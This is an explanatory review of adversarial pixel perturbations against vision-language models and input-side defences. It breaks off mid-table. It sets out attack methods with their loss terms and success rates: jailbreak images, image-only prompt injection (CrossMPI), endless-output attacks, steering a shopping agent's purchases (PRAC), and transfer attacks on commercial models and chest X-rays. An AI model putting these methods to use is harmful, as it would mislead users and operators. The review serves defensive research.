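# Adversarial image perturbations against vision-language models, and lightweight defences that act on the input image

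## How does a vision-language model read an image, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a table and ask what is on it, or a scanned bill and ask for the total. Many papers call such a model a large vision-language model (LVLM) or a multimodal large language model (MLLM).

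An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model fail in a way that an attacker wants. People usually see nothing wrong with the altered image. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model (VLM) produces free text, so an attacker can aim for a wrong answer, a forbidden answer or one that never stops. Input-side defences try to prevent this by altering or checking the image before the model uses it, without retraining the model. Judging these defences requires knowing roughly how the model turns pixels into an answer.

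### From pixels to words in LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model with few parts and fixed sizes. It is old for the field, but researchers still experiment on it, as in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). The model has a vision encoder (the network that turns an image into a list of vectors), a language model called Vicuna, and a small projector between the two. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the language model holds more than 95% of the parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

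The software first makes the picture square. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes padding it, while Neo and colleagues describe cropping it. The software then resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the image becomes a list of 338,688 numbers.

The vision encoder cuts this square into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, for a total of 576. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side and holds 588 colour values. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, where each vector can take in information from all the others. The output is one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch. The projector, a two-layer network, converts each of these into a visual token, a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. That length is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter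 version that *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) examines and 5,120 in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes.

The language model receives the 576 visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question as a single sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats until it produces an end marker. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this encoder-projector-language-model design typical of current systems, and notes that visual and text tokens pass through the same transformer blocks. A text token must come from a fixed vocabulary, but a visual token can be any vector that the encoder and projector produce. Attackers exploit the fact that this vector changes smoothly as pixel values change.

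The visual tokens keep much of the picture's layout. Neo and colleagues took 4,318 photographs containing a small object that the model could identify, and replaced selected visual tokens with an average token. When they replaced the tokens at the object's position, about 13 of the 576, a third of the descriptions that had named the object no longer did. When they also replaced the immediately neighbouring tokens, for about 33 in total, the figure rose to 72%. A few dozen tokens can therefore carry most of the information the model uses to name an object, so an attack or a defence that disturbs those patches can change the answer while leaving the rest of the image intact.

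Other models divide images differently and produce different numbers of tokens. InternVL3.5 takes 448 by 448 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, which leaves 256. It can also split a large image into several sub-images. In the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* uses, LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of 576 tokens each, for a maximum of 2,880. Qwen2.5-VL works at the image's own resolution, so its token count varies. A defence that relies on a fixed grid of patches therefore needs to be adjusted for different models.

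### How image vectors come to match words

The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs one vector per input. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for each image and its own text, and lowers it for the billion or so mismatched combinations. After training, the vector for a photograph of a dog lies closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the vectors for captions about other things. CLIP can then classify an image without further training by comparing its vector with those of several candidate captions and picking the closest.

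This learned match between image vectors and text vectors is called cross-modal alignment. A VLM needs a second round of it because CLIP aligns images with vectors from its own text encoder, which Vicuna, a different network, can't use. To train the first LLaVA model, Liu, Li and colleagues (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, until the language model could reproduce the captions. They then trained the projector and language model together on questions and answers about images.

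*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens inside 15 VLMs with the vectors that the same language models compute for words in ordinary sentences. On average across models and layers, 68% of visual tokens had a nearby word that described the image. GPT-5 made these judgements, which agreed substantially with human ones. The study also trained projectors for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. The resulting captions were usable but clearly worse, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for encoders with CLIP-style training. This suggests that a projector can build some alignment by itself, but much of the quality comes from the encoder.

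These training objectives all reward a match on ordinary images. None of them includes a term for deliberately altered images, and they don't specify what the encoder should do with images that differ slightly from ordinary ones.

### Budgets, and why tiny changes add up

The image is a list of numbers $x$, and the perturbation is a list $d$ of the same length. The model receives $x + d$. The perturbation budget $e$ is the most that any colour value may move up or down. Researchers call this an $\ell_\infty$ limit and usually write ε for the budget.

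Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 1/255 allows a change of 1, the smallest that such a file can store.

Changing pixel values by at most one level (1/255) is enough to make CLIP misclassify most images. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists CLIP's accuracy on nine image collections under such an attack. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on pictures of pet breeds and from 83.9% to 0.7% on pictures of food. The highest accuracy under attack on any of the nine is 14.7%.

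Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard explanation for this, and it needs only a linear score. Suppose a model multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. The perturbation moves the score by the sum of $w_i d_i$. An attacker who knows the weights sets $d_i = +e$ wherever the weight is positive and $d_i = -e$ wherever it is negative. Every term now pushes in the same direction, and the score moves by

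$$e \sum_i |w_i|,$$

which is the most that the budget permits. The sum grows with the number of inputs, while the visible change to any one pixel does not. Take the 338,688 numbers of a LLaVA-1.5 image, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with weights of size 0.001. A budget of 8/255 moves the score by about 10.6. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out and typically moves it by about 0.02, nearly 600 times less. This is why a model can shrug off grainy photographs and still collapse under a perturbation that looks fainter than the grain.

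Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances because designers build them from nearly linear pieces to make training easier. As evidence, they reported that a perturbation computed from the linear approximation alone made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

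### Computing the perturbation

For a deep network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient and takes many small steps. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a general-purpose attack:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

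Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, starting from the original or from a random point within the budget. $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the output $y$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases, and "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size $a$ is a fraction of the budget. The projection $\Pi$ brings any value that differs from the original by more than $e$ back within that limit.

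For a VLM, $y$ is a piece of text, and the loss is the sum of −log *p* over its tokens, each conditioned on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. If $y$ is the correct answer, increasing the loss makes that answer less probable. To make the model produce a particular sentence, an attacker uses that sentence as $y$ and subtracts the step, which makes the sentence more probable. Both attacks backpropagate the gradient through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. A variant that needs less compute uses only the encoder and pushes its patch vectors away from their original values.

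Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They tested small classifiers on digits and thumbnails, so the result may not hold for a VLM with billions of parameters. Finding the true worst case is intractable in practice, so a failed attack does not rule out that another would succeed.

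### What the attacker knows

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. The perturbation budget is one of the capabilities. They concede that it matches real threats poorly, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within a limit such as 8/255, but they defend it as a well-defined minimum, since a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under looser limits.

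An attacker's knowledge has two parts, which papers often fail to separate. The first is knowledge of the model. An attacker who has the weights (white-box access) can run PGD directly. One who doesn't (black-box access) can send queries, or compute the perturbation on a similar model and hope that it transfers. Transferred attacks are usually weaker: one network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones. With VLMs, an attacker may have white-box access to only part of the model, because a company can keep its language model private and still use a public encoder. The original LLaVA used CLIP's encoder unchanged, so anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of that part.

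The second part is knowledge of the defence. A defence-unaware attack is computed on the undefended model by someone who does not know that a defence exists or how it works. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and optimises the perturbation through it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls the corresponding attackers "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge", and describes an intermediate attacker who knows the detection method but does not have the trained detector. The meaning of "grey-box" varies between papers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses it for partial knowledge and access, a level between white-box and black-box, while some defence papers use it for an attacker who has the whole model but knows nothing of the defence.

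Carlini and colleagues call tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" because they follow an old rule from cryptography. Under this rule, designers assume that the method will become known and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as random numbers newly drawn for each image.

### Where a defence can act

Defenders can retrain the model through adversarial training. Each step computes a perturbation against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In Fu and Zhang's table, TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained this way, raises accuracy on attacked pet pictures from 1.0% to 38.4% but lowers accuracy on clean ones from 87.4% to 62.1%. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, add that such training takes a lot of computation and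 generalises badly to attacks it did not include.

Defenders can also leave the model's weights unchanged and process the input image instead. An input-side defence may blur the image, replace suspicious pixels, or reject the image if it fails a check. Purification, the most ambitious kind, tries to restore the clean image, often with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noise into pictures. One input-side method in the same table, TTC, adds a counter-perturbation and reaches 57.9% on attacked pet pictures while keeping 83.4% on clean ones. Its apparent advantage over retraining may be overstated, because Fu and Zhang do not specify whether the attacker optimised through each defence. An attack that ignores the defence makes a method that leaves the weights unchanged look stronger than it is.

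The last place a defence can act is inside the model. CLIPure, for instance, lets the encoder process the attacked image and then corrects the resulting vector. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service rarely have, but they can alter the image without that access.

### Counting successes and costs

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met. The defence success rate is the share on which it is not met once the defence is on. Clean cost is the task score lost on unattacked images when the defence is on, in points. Suppose someone tests ten images:

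| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images on which the attacker succeeds | 9 | 2 |
| Attacked images with a correct answer | 1 | 5 |
| Clean images with a correct answer | 9 | 8 |

The attack success rate falls from 90% to 20%, so the defence success rate is 80%. The clean score falls 10 points, from 90% to 80%.

Papers tend to leave out the middle row, which covers the three of the ten attacked images where the attacker failed but the user still got no correct answer. Whether an attack counts as failed depends on its goal. In *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an endless-output attack as successful when a stretch of text repeats at least five times in a row, and a misleading attack as successful when the answer contains the keyword of the attacker's chosen label. Under the second rule, a defence counts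 as successful even if it makes the model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues did see garbled or missing answers under some of the rival defences they tested.

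## What can an attacker achieve by changing pixels?

The attacker's goal determines the loss, which determines what the perturbation does to the model. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong et al., 2025) sorts attacks by goal into three groups. Untargeted attacks succeed with any wrong output, targeted attacks require one particular output, and jailbreaks make a model produce content it should refuse. Other attacks fit none of these groups well, such as those that aim for an endless answer or an ordinary-looking online purchase. Some goals are much harder to reach than others, even with the same model and budget.

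### Wrong answers and chosen answers

An untargeted attack only has to make the correct answer improbable. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) tested a white-box untargeted attack on LLaVA-1.5 using APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. The captions were scored with CIDEr, which is high when a caption shares distinctive wording with human-written captions. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the score fell from 115.13 to 31.35 at a budget of 2/255 and to 14.95 at 4/255. At 16/255 it was 2.66, which means the captions had almost nothing in common with the human ones.

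Chen and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for clean and attacked images. They moved further apart through successive layers of the vision encoder and stayed apart in the language model. The attack grew stronger with more steps and with smaller steps, so its success depends partly on precise pixel values.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen in advance, on the same four open models. They used 1,000 source photographs from ImageNet and paired each at random with a target photograph. The untargeted attack maximised the mean squared distance between the encoder's vectors for the altered image and for the original. The targeted attack minimised the distance to the vectors of the target photograph. A small language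 model then compared one-sentence descriptions and judged whether each attack had succeeded. The table gives success rates at a budget of 0.05 of the full range, or about 13/255.

| Model | Any wrong description | Description of the target photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

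A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it has to move the vectors to one particular place within the budget, rather than in any direction away from the original. Pairing images with targets at random makes this especially hard, since the attack may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. A real attacker could pick a closer target, as in Zini and colleagues' example of Granite-Vision describing a military tank as an ambulance. Raising the budget to 0.20 increased the targeted success rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0% but left it at 1.6% on Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5 may resist this particular loss rather than targeted attacks in general, because it is as easy to make it misdescribe an image as the other models when any error counts as a success.

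Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, narrow the target further, to one detail of a picture. In their example, the model gives the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat but still describes the road correctly. They compute the perturbation on a Q-Former, a type of projector that condenses an image into 32 vectors. Three loss terms reward a match with the attacker's text:

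- how close the best-matching of the 32 vectors lies to the text's own vector
- how probable the text is as a description of the image
- how strongly a classifier rates image and text as belonging together

Another term keeps the vectors unrelated to the target near their original values. Cao and colleagues count how often the attacked question gets the attacker's answer and how often unrelated questions still get correct answers. The second count matters because a user who doubts one answer may test the model with another question about the same picture.

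### Forbidden answers and instructions hidden in the image

Qi and colleagues, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used an image to get past a model's refusals. They had the model's weights and optimised the image to make malicious outputs more likely, according to *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Zini and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a single optimised image can jailbreak aligned models universally, so the attacker doesn't need a new image for each harmful request.

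Pixels give an attacker more freedom than a fixed vocabulary does, but Ye and colleagues also blame VLMs' vulnerability on how developers train them. Developers tend to freeze the vision encoder when they teach a language model to handle images, so the encoder gets no safety training. This tuning can also weaken the refusal behaviour that the language model learned earlier.

The attacker in a jailbreak is often the user, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim of someone else who has planted instructions in the material the model reads. Yang and colleagues built a prompt injection attack, CrossMPI, that changes only the image but makes the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. In the tests on COCO photographs, the attacker's question was "What is the animal in the picture?" and the attacker's picture showed a sheep. The attack succeeds if the model responds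 about a sheep when the user has asked something else about a different photograph.

The main term of the loss makes the attacker's answer probable. A second term pulls the language model's hidden states, the vectors computed at each layer, towards the ones produced by the attacker's own question and picture. It applies to three middle layers, where Yang and colleagues believe the model combines the image and question. To find these layers in one version of MiniGPT-4, they trained a small classifier on each layer to name the animal in a picture, then varied the question. Rewording the question barely affected accuracy at layers 13 to 15, but asking about a plant instead of an animal cut it by about 25%. A third term suppresses fine-grained noise. Each step averages the loss over the image and five altered copies, including one rotated and one blurred.

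With a budget of 16/255, CrossMPI succeeded in 66.36% of cases on average when Yang and colleagues computed the perturbation on one model and tested it on another. The rate reached 99.24% on the model used to compute the perturbation. Writing the instruction into the picture as visible text worked less than 5% of the time on average.

In some of these successes, the model may have misperceived the picture rather than followed an injected instruction. A model that mistakes a photograph for one of a cat, for example, can mention a cat without following a different instruction. One rival method, CI, only pushes the image's vectors towards those of the attacker's picture, yet it scored 40.73% on average by the same measure. On Qwen2.5-VL with ImageNet photographs, it scored 56.36%, compared with 29.41% for CrossMPI. The evidence for targeting the middle layers is also weak. On one target model,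 the success rate was 89.20% when optimising at early layers, 90.16% at middle layers and 87.25% at final layers.

### Answers that never end

An attacker can also look for an image that makes the model unlikely to produce the token that ends its answer, so it keeps writing. The answer may still begin correctly. The extra output uses computing time and energy that the operator pays for, and it delays other users.

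The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that one such attack, Verbose Images, made answers 7.87 times as long on COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet, averaged over four models. The increase in running time ranged from roughly twice as long for InstructBLIP to 24 times as long for BLIP. A later method, LingoLoop, makes the model repeat itself until it reaches the operator's length limit. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes tests on InstructBLIP, InternVL3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 300 PGD steps at 8/255, and reports energy in joules and delay in seconds as well as token counts.

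LingoLoop can push outputs up to the length limit but not past it, so a low limit caps the damage from each request, though it also cuts off long answers for anyone who needs them. An attacker who also controls the text can do more. Verbose-Text Induction, which optimises the image and prompt together, obtained over 10,000 tokens from a single query. For video models, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes VidDoS, which overlays the same precomputed pattern on any video, so it needs no optimisation while the video is running. On three models, it lengthened outputs more than 205-fold and delays more than 15-fold.

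### Steering a shopping agent

Some VLMs act as computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and decide where to click. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tests whether a dishonest seller who controls only one product photograph on a shopping page can get such an agent to buy that product.

Their attack, PRAC, can't aim for a fixed answer, because the place to click depends on where the site puts the product. It targets attention instead, the weights that set how much each token takes in from every other token. For the words that the agent writes as it makes its choice, the attack maximises

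$$\log \frac{\text{attention to the seller's photograph}}{\text{attention to the whole screenshot}}.$$

Seip and Hein average this over all five positions in the product grid and vary the competing products, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one page. They leave out words and parts of the model that draw little on the image. The photograph still shows the real product, and no colour value changes by more than 8/255.

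On a mock shopping site with five products, agents picked the target product about 20% of the time when its image was unaltered, the rate expected by chance, and 83.7% of the time on average when it was altered. Optimising the image for the agent's written output was less effective. With Qwen3-VL, this approach had a success rate of 60.2%, compared with 93.3% for PRAC, when the agent wrote out its reasoning first. When the agent only issued a click, the rates were 32.5% for this approach and 80.8% for PRAC.

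The result looks like a normal purchase, so Seip and Hein doubt that existing filters would detect it, since they target harmful requests or suspicious text. But the attacker needs the weights of the agent's model or a closely related one, and must know how the site lays out its products.

### Why attacking the encoder is enough

For many goals, the attacker can compute the perturbation without using the language model. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack only the vision encoder and argue that the damage must reach the language model.

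Their argument assumes a projector that consists of a single matrix $W$. If the perturbation shifts the encoder's patch vectors by a total distance of $\Delta$, the visual tokens shift by at least

$$\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\Delta,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, the smallest singular value of the matrix, is the least it can stretch any vector. As long as this value is above zero, the projector can't cancel the shift. The guarantee is narrower than it may appear. It doesn't cover the two-layer projector of LLaVA-1.5, and a language model can receive shifted tokens and still answer correctly. The experiments are therefore the better evidence.

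An attack's effect also depends on which vectors it targets. Earlier attacks often targeted CLIP's class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, but LLaVA and similar models use the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues derive that an attack on the class token disturbs the patch vectors by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as an equally strong direct attack, where $n$ is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is less than a fifth. VEAttack therefore minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch vectors, without using a question, a correct answer or any part of the language model.

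Mei and colleagues report that their attack, with budgets of at most 4/255, cut performance by 94.5% on captioning and by 75.7% on question answering. It took about an eighth of the time of an earlier attack that went through the whole model. It also transferred between tasks, because the altered patch vectors reach the language model whatever the user asks. A perturbation computed on the whole model to spoil captions did little harm to question answering, and vice versa, because it depends on one kind of output.

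The saving grows with the size of the language model. Zini and colleagues put the encoder's share of all parameters at 18% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.6% for FastVLM-7B. The share is 0.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses the same encoder as the 3-billion one, so backpropagating through the encoder takes no more computation for the larger model.

An encoder-only attack has less control over what the model writes, as the low targeted success rates reported by Zini and colleagues suggest. PRAC and CrossMPI still require a language model's weights because they depend on how the language model uses the image.

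### Newer open models fall just as far

Most early attacks targeted models such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, so better training might since have removed the weakness. Chen and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 and two recent small models, all without defences. The scores are percent accuracy on TextVQA, which contains questions about words visible in photographs, and VQAv2, which contains general questions about pictures.

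| Model | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 2/255 | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.61 | 14.88 | 10.92 | 76.40 | 36.30 | 30.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.10 | 10.74 | 4.36 | 80.44 | 22.20 | 14.58 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.47 | 26.66 | 18.28 | 75.82 | 39.34 | 34.14 |

On clean TextVQA images, Qwen3.5-4B scores 22 points higher than LLaVA-1.5. Under attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it scores more than 6 points lower than LLaVA-1.5 and keeps only 6% of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B scores higher than LLaVA-1.5 under attack, but mostly because its clean accuracy is higher. It keeps 24% of that accuracy, close to LLaVA-1.5's 22%.

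These are close to worst-case figures. The attacker had the weights and the correct answers, and Chen and colleagues kept the lowest score from up to five attempts on each image. A single attempt would do somewhat less damage, but the extra attempts are unlikely to account for a drop of nearly 67 points. They measured the attacked scores on 500 images per dataset and the clean scores on the full sets.

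### Do perturbations carry over to closed models?

Companies keep the weights of their commercial models private, so attacks on these models usually rely on transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies the hardest case, in which the attacker never queries the target while optimising the image.

One experiment examined why encoder attacks transfer poorly by comparing, for the same pictures, the 20% of patches that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA. The overlap (shared patches divided by all patches in either set) was 0.112, about what two random selections of that size would give. An attack that concentrates on the patches most important to one encoder may therefore miss those the target model uses. Patches chosen for their relevance to a written caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223.

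The Grounding-Driven Attack starts from a one-sentence caption and concentrates most of its perturbation on the image patches that match it. Its loss pushes the image's vector away from the caption's and all the encoder's vectors away from their original values. An extra term applies to the patches that correspond to each noun phrase. To attack commercial models, Zhang and colleagues optimised the perturbation over three CLIP encoders at once and randomly transformed the image during optimisation. The attack made GPT-4o give a wrong caption in 80.0% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66.8% and GPT-5.4 in 81.7%. Three older encoder attacks, using the same encoders and transformations, succeeded in between 36.9% and 64.3% of cases. Three of the four attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.4 than on the older GPT-4o.

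These rates are less alarming than they look because the stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the image. The attack gives every pixel a fifth of that budget and divides the rest among pixels in proportion to their relevance. If the average relevance is a quarter of the maximum, the most relevant pixels may change by about 27/255, more than three times a uniform limit of 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues let a VLM decide whether a caption counted as wrong. In their tests on open models, with perturbations computed on a single encoder, the attack succeeded on 55.4% of images with LLaVA. Yet the average CLIP similarity between LLaVA's captions and the clean images fell only from 0.315 to 0.297, so many of the captions judged wrong were probably still roughly about the right scene. On OpenFlamingo, where an older attack succeeded 97.0% of the time, similarity fell from 0.319 to 0.223. GPT-4o's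 captions under the stronger attack averaged 0.257, which suggests more serious errors than LLaVA's.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on medical images, where errors can do more harm than in holiday photographs. They used 100 chest X-rays on GPT-4.1, with four possible diagnoses, and the attack success rate was 61%. In one case the model's answer changed from a correct finding of lung opacity to COVID-19, with high stated confidence and a description of matching signs. If GPT-4.1 also misreads some clean X-rays, the attack accounts for less than 61%.

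Attacks with other goals often fail to transfer to models they were not computed on. Schaeffer and colleagues report this for jailbreaks in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. CrossMPI's success rate averaged 66.36% but varied widely between models. It was 81.37% to 96.08% on InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA, where Yang and colleagues had computed the perturbations on models of similar design. On Qwen2.5-VL it was only 12.75% to 29.41%, even though they had computed the perturbations on that model's predecessor. Perturbations from three less closely related models succeeded only about 10% of the time when Qwen2.5-VL was tested on TextVQA images. In the shopping tests, three agents chose the seller's product 16.7% to 24.2% of the time, roughly as often as chance, when the attack was made without access to the agent's model.

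The two bodies of evidence are compatible if transfer depends on the attacker's goal. A caption can be wrong in many ways, so a perturbation that disrupts one encoder's reading of the image has a fair chance of causing some error in another model. A jailbreak or an injected instruction needs a specific response from a language model that was not used in the optimisation. Zini and colleagues found the same difference within a single model, where they nearly always caused some error but far less often the one they wanted. Cao and colleagues report an exception, a targeted attack that transfers to Gemini and GPT models.

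Even the more demanding attacks can transfer from an open model to its close relatives. Seip and Hein found that PRAC, when computed on one model, also works on fine-tuned versions of that model. Several companies build their agents by fine-tuning open models, so keeping the final weights secret gives them little protection. Mei and colleagues observed that a robust encoder makes its own VLM harder to attack, but that perturbations computed against such an encoder transfer better to other models.

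## Why do defences built for image classifiers fit these models poorly?

Many defences built for image classifiers, including compression, smoothing, denoising and purification, take an image and return an image, so they can run in front of a VLM without modification. Several groups that build defences for VLMs argue that these older methods fit poorly. Loss of detail is a simpler explanation, with stronger evidence, than cross-modal alignment, the reason these groups usually give. Many of the older methods destroy small details that a classifier doesn't need but a VLM may.

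### The claim and its support

In their paper on the SIGN defence, Zhang and colleagues argue that methods from traditional computer vision overlook the alignment between image and text, and so make a VLM's answers worse. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier detectors, purifiers and training methods handle only one modality, so they can't account for the interactions between image and language that an attacker exploits.

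*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack on CLIP moves the image's vector away from the vector of the matching text, while the text vectors stay where they were. Most defences adjust one side and treat the other as fixed. In the paper's method, the text vectors generate extra inputs for the image encoder, and the resulting image vector is used to adjust the text vectors. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, CLIP classified 1.15% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly without a defence and 58.42% with this one. The best rival defence that needed no training reached 49.77%.

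That lead is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained their method, so the extra 9 points may come from the training rather than from repairing both the image and text vectors. On aircraft photographs, the untrained rival scored 17.40% and their method 15.18%. On pictures of textures, one round of mutual correction raised accuracy from 38.5% to 54.5%, although the image vector was already within about two millionths of its final position. The gain therefore probably came from the text vectors, which represent the candidate labels in CLIP. LLaVA has no such labels for a defence to adjust.

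All of these results measure how often CLIP picks the right label from a fixed list, and Fu and Zhang use the same setting for their overview of VLM defences. Much of the work described as VLM defence therefore still uses a classifier's test. Fares and colleagues also test their detector on captions and answers, but they report that it catches attacks on two ordinary classifiers as well. To tell whether the older methods fit VLMs badly, and why, we have to look at what a VLM requires from an image that a classifier doesn't.

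### What a VLM needs from an image

A classifier is correct if the right label gets the highest score, so a defence can blur the image and lower every score without harm as long as that label still scores highest. A VLM passes the language model a vector for every patch, and the next question may concern any of them. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, losing about 13 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens could be enough to stop the model from naming an object.

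An average over the whole image can hide damage to a few patches. Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between the encoder's outputs for an image before and after SIGN. If they averaged over patches, 13 of 576 could fall to 0.6 with the rest unchanged, and the mean would still be 0.99. SIGN's scores on clean images don't suggest that this happens, but the similarity figure alone couldn't rule it out.

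Text in an image is especially easy to damage. Blurring a few strokes can make a 3 look like an 8, while a dog is still recognisable when its fur loses its texture. Errors also compound, because a written answer may depend on many correct readings. If errors are independent, a model that reads each digit correctly 95% of the time gets a ten-digit phone number right about 60% of the time.

Classifiers and VLMs also differ in input size. Classifiers commonly take a square image of about 224 pixels a side, so a purifier that works at 256 pixels a side can shrink its input with little loss. Many current VLMs process documents and screenshots at native resolution, and shrinking those images to 256 pixels a side can remove most of their pixels.

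A model with open-ended output can fail in more ways than a classifier. Besides the garbled and missing answers mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues saw endless repetition under some of the defences they compared. They link these failures to masking large areas of the image, as some defences made for VLMs do. The risk comes from changing too much of the image, which a defence designed for VLMs can do as easily as an older one.

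### The AgenticPure tests

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested resolution and fine detail directly in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They placed purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, and gave the agent two tasks. The first was to answer TextVQA questions about photographs at their original size. The second was to pick a product on a rendered shop page of 960 by 540 pixels. The page has a search box that names the product and five product cards, each showing an ImageNet photograph of 176 by 176 pixels above a product number, a price and a rating.

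Their protocol, AgenticPure, has three steps:

- **Adapt.** Each purifier works on overlapping tiles of the full-size image, 256 pixels a side, and the software blends the tiles back together. Nothing has to shrink.
- **Attack.** The main attacks are defence-unaware. The budget is 8/255 on TextVQA and 64/255 on the shop pages, where people can see the change but still recognise the product. Some perturbations are optimised to survive the rescaling and JPEG compression that websites apply.
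- **Read.** Comparisons hold the clean cost level. If a purifier costs 3 points on clean pages, its rivals are the settings of JPEG, noise or colour reduction that cost at most 3 points.

Lin and colleagues chose their settings using 250 questions and 200 clean pages. They then repeated the main measurements on up to 1,000 new questions and on new pages with different product categories. They also ran the purifiers on the classifier tasks from the original papers and got accuracies within statistical error of the published ones, so faulty copies of the purifiers are unlikely to explain the results below.

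### What shrinking the image costs

The main test is of Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a purifier made for classifiers. It adds random noise to the picture, with more in the regions that draw the model's attention, and then a diffusion model removes the noise. The diffusion model works on 256 by 256 pixel pictures, so DC's official software shrinks every input to that size. Lin and colleagues compared this version with one that uses tiles. The table shows how many points each version loses on clean images.

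| Task and model | Shrunk to 256 by 256 | Tiles at full size |
|---|---|---|
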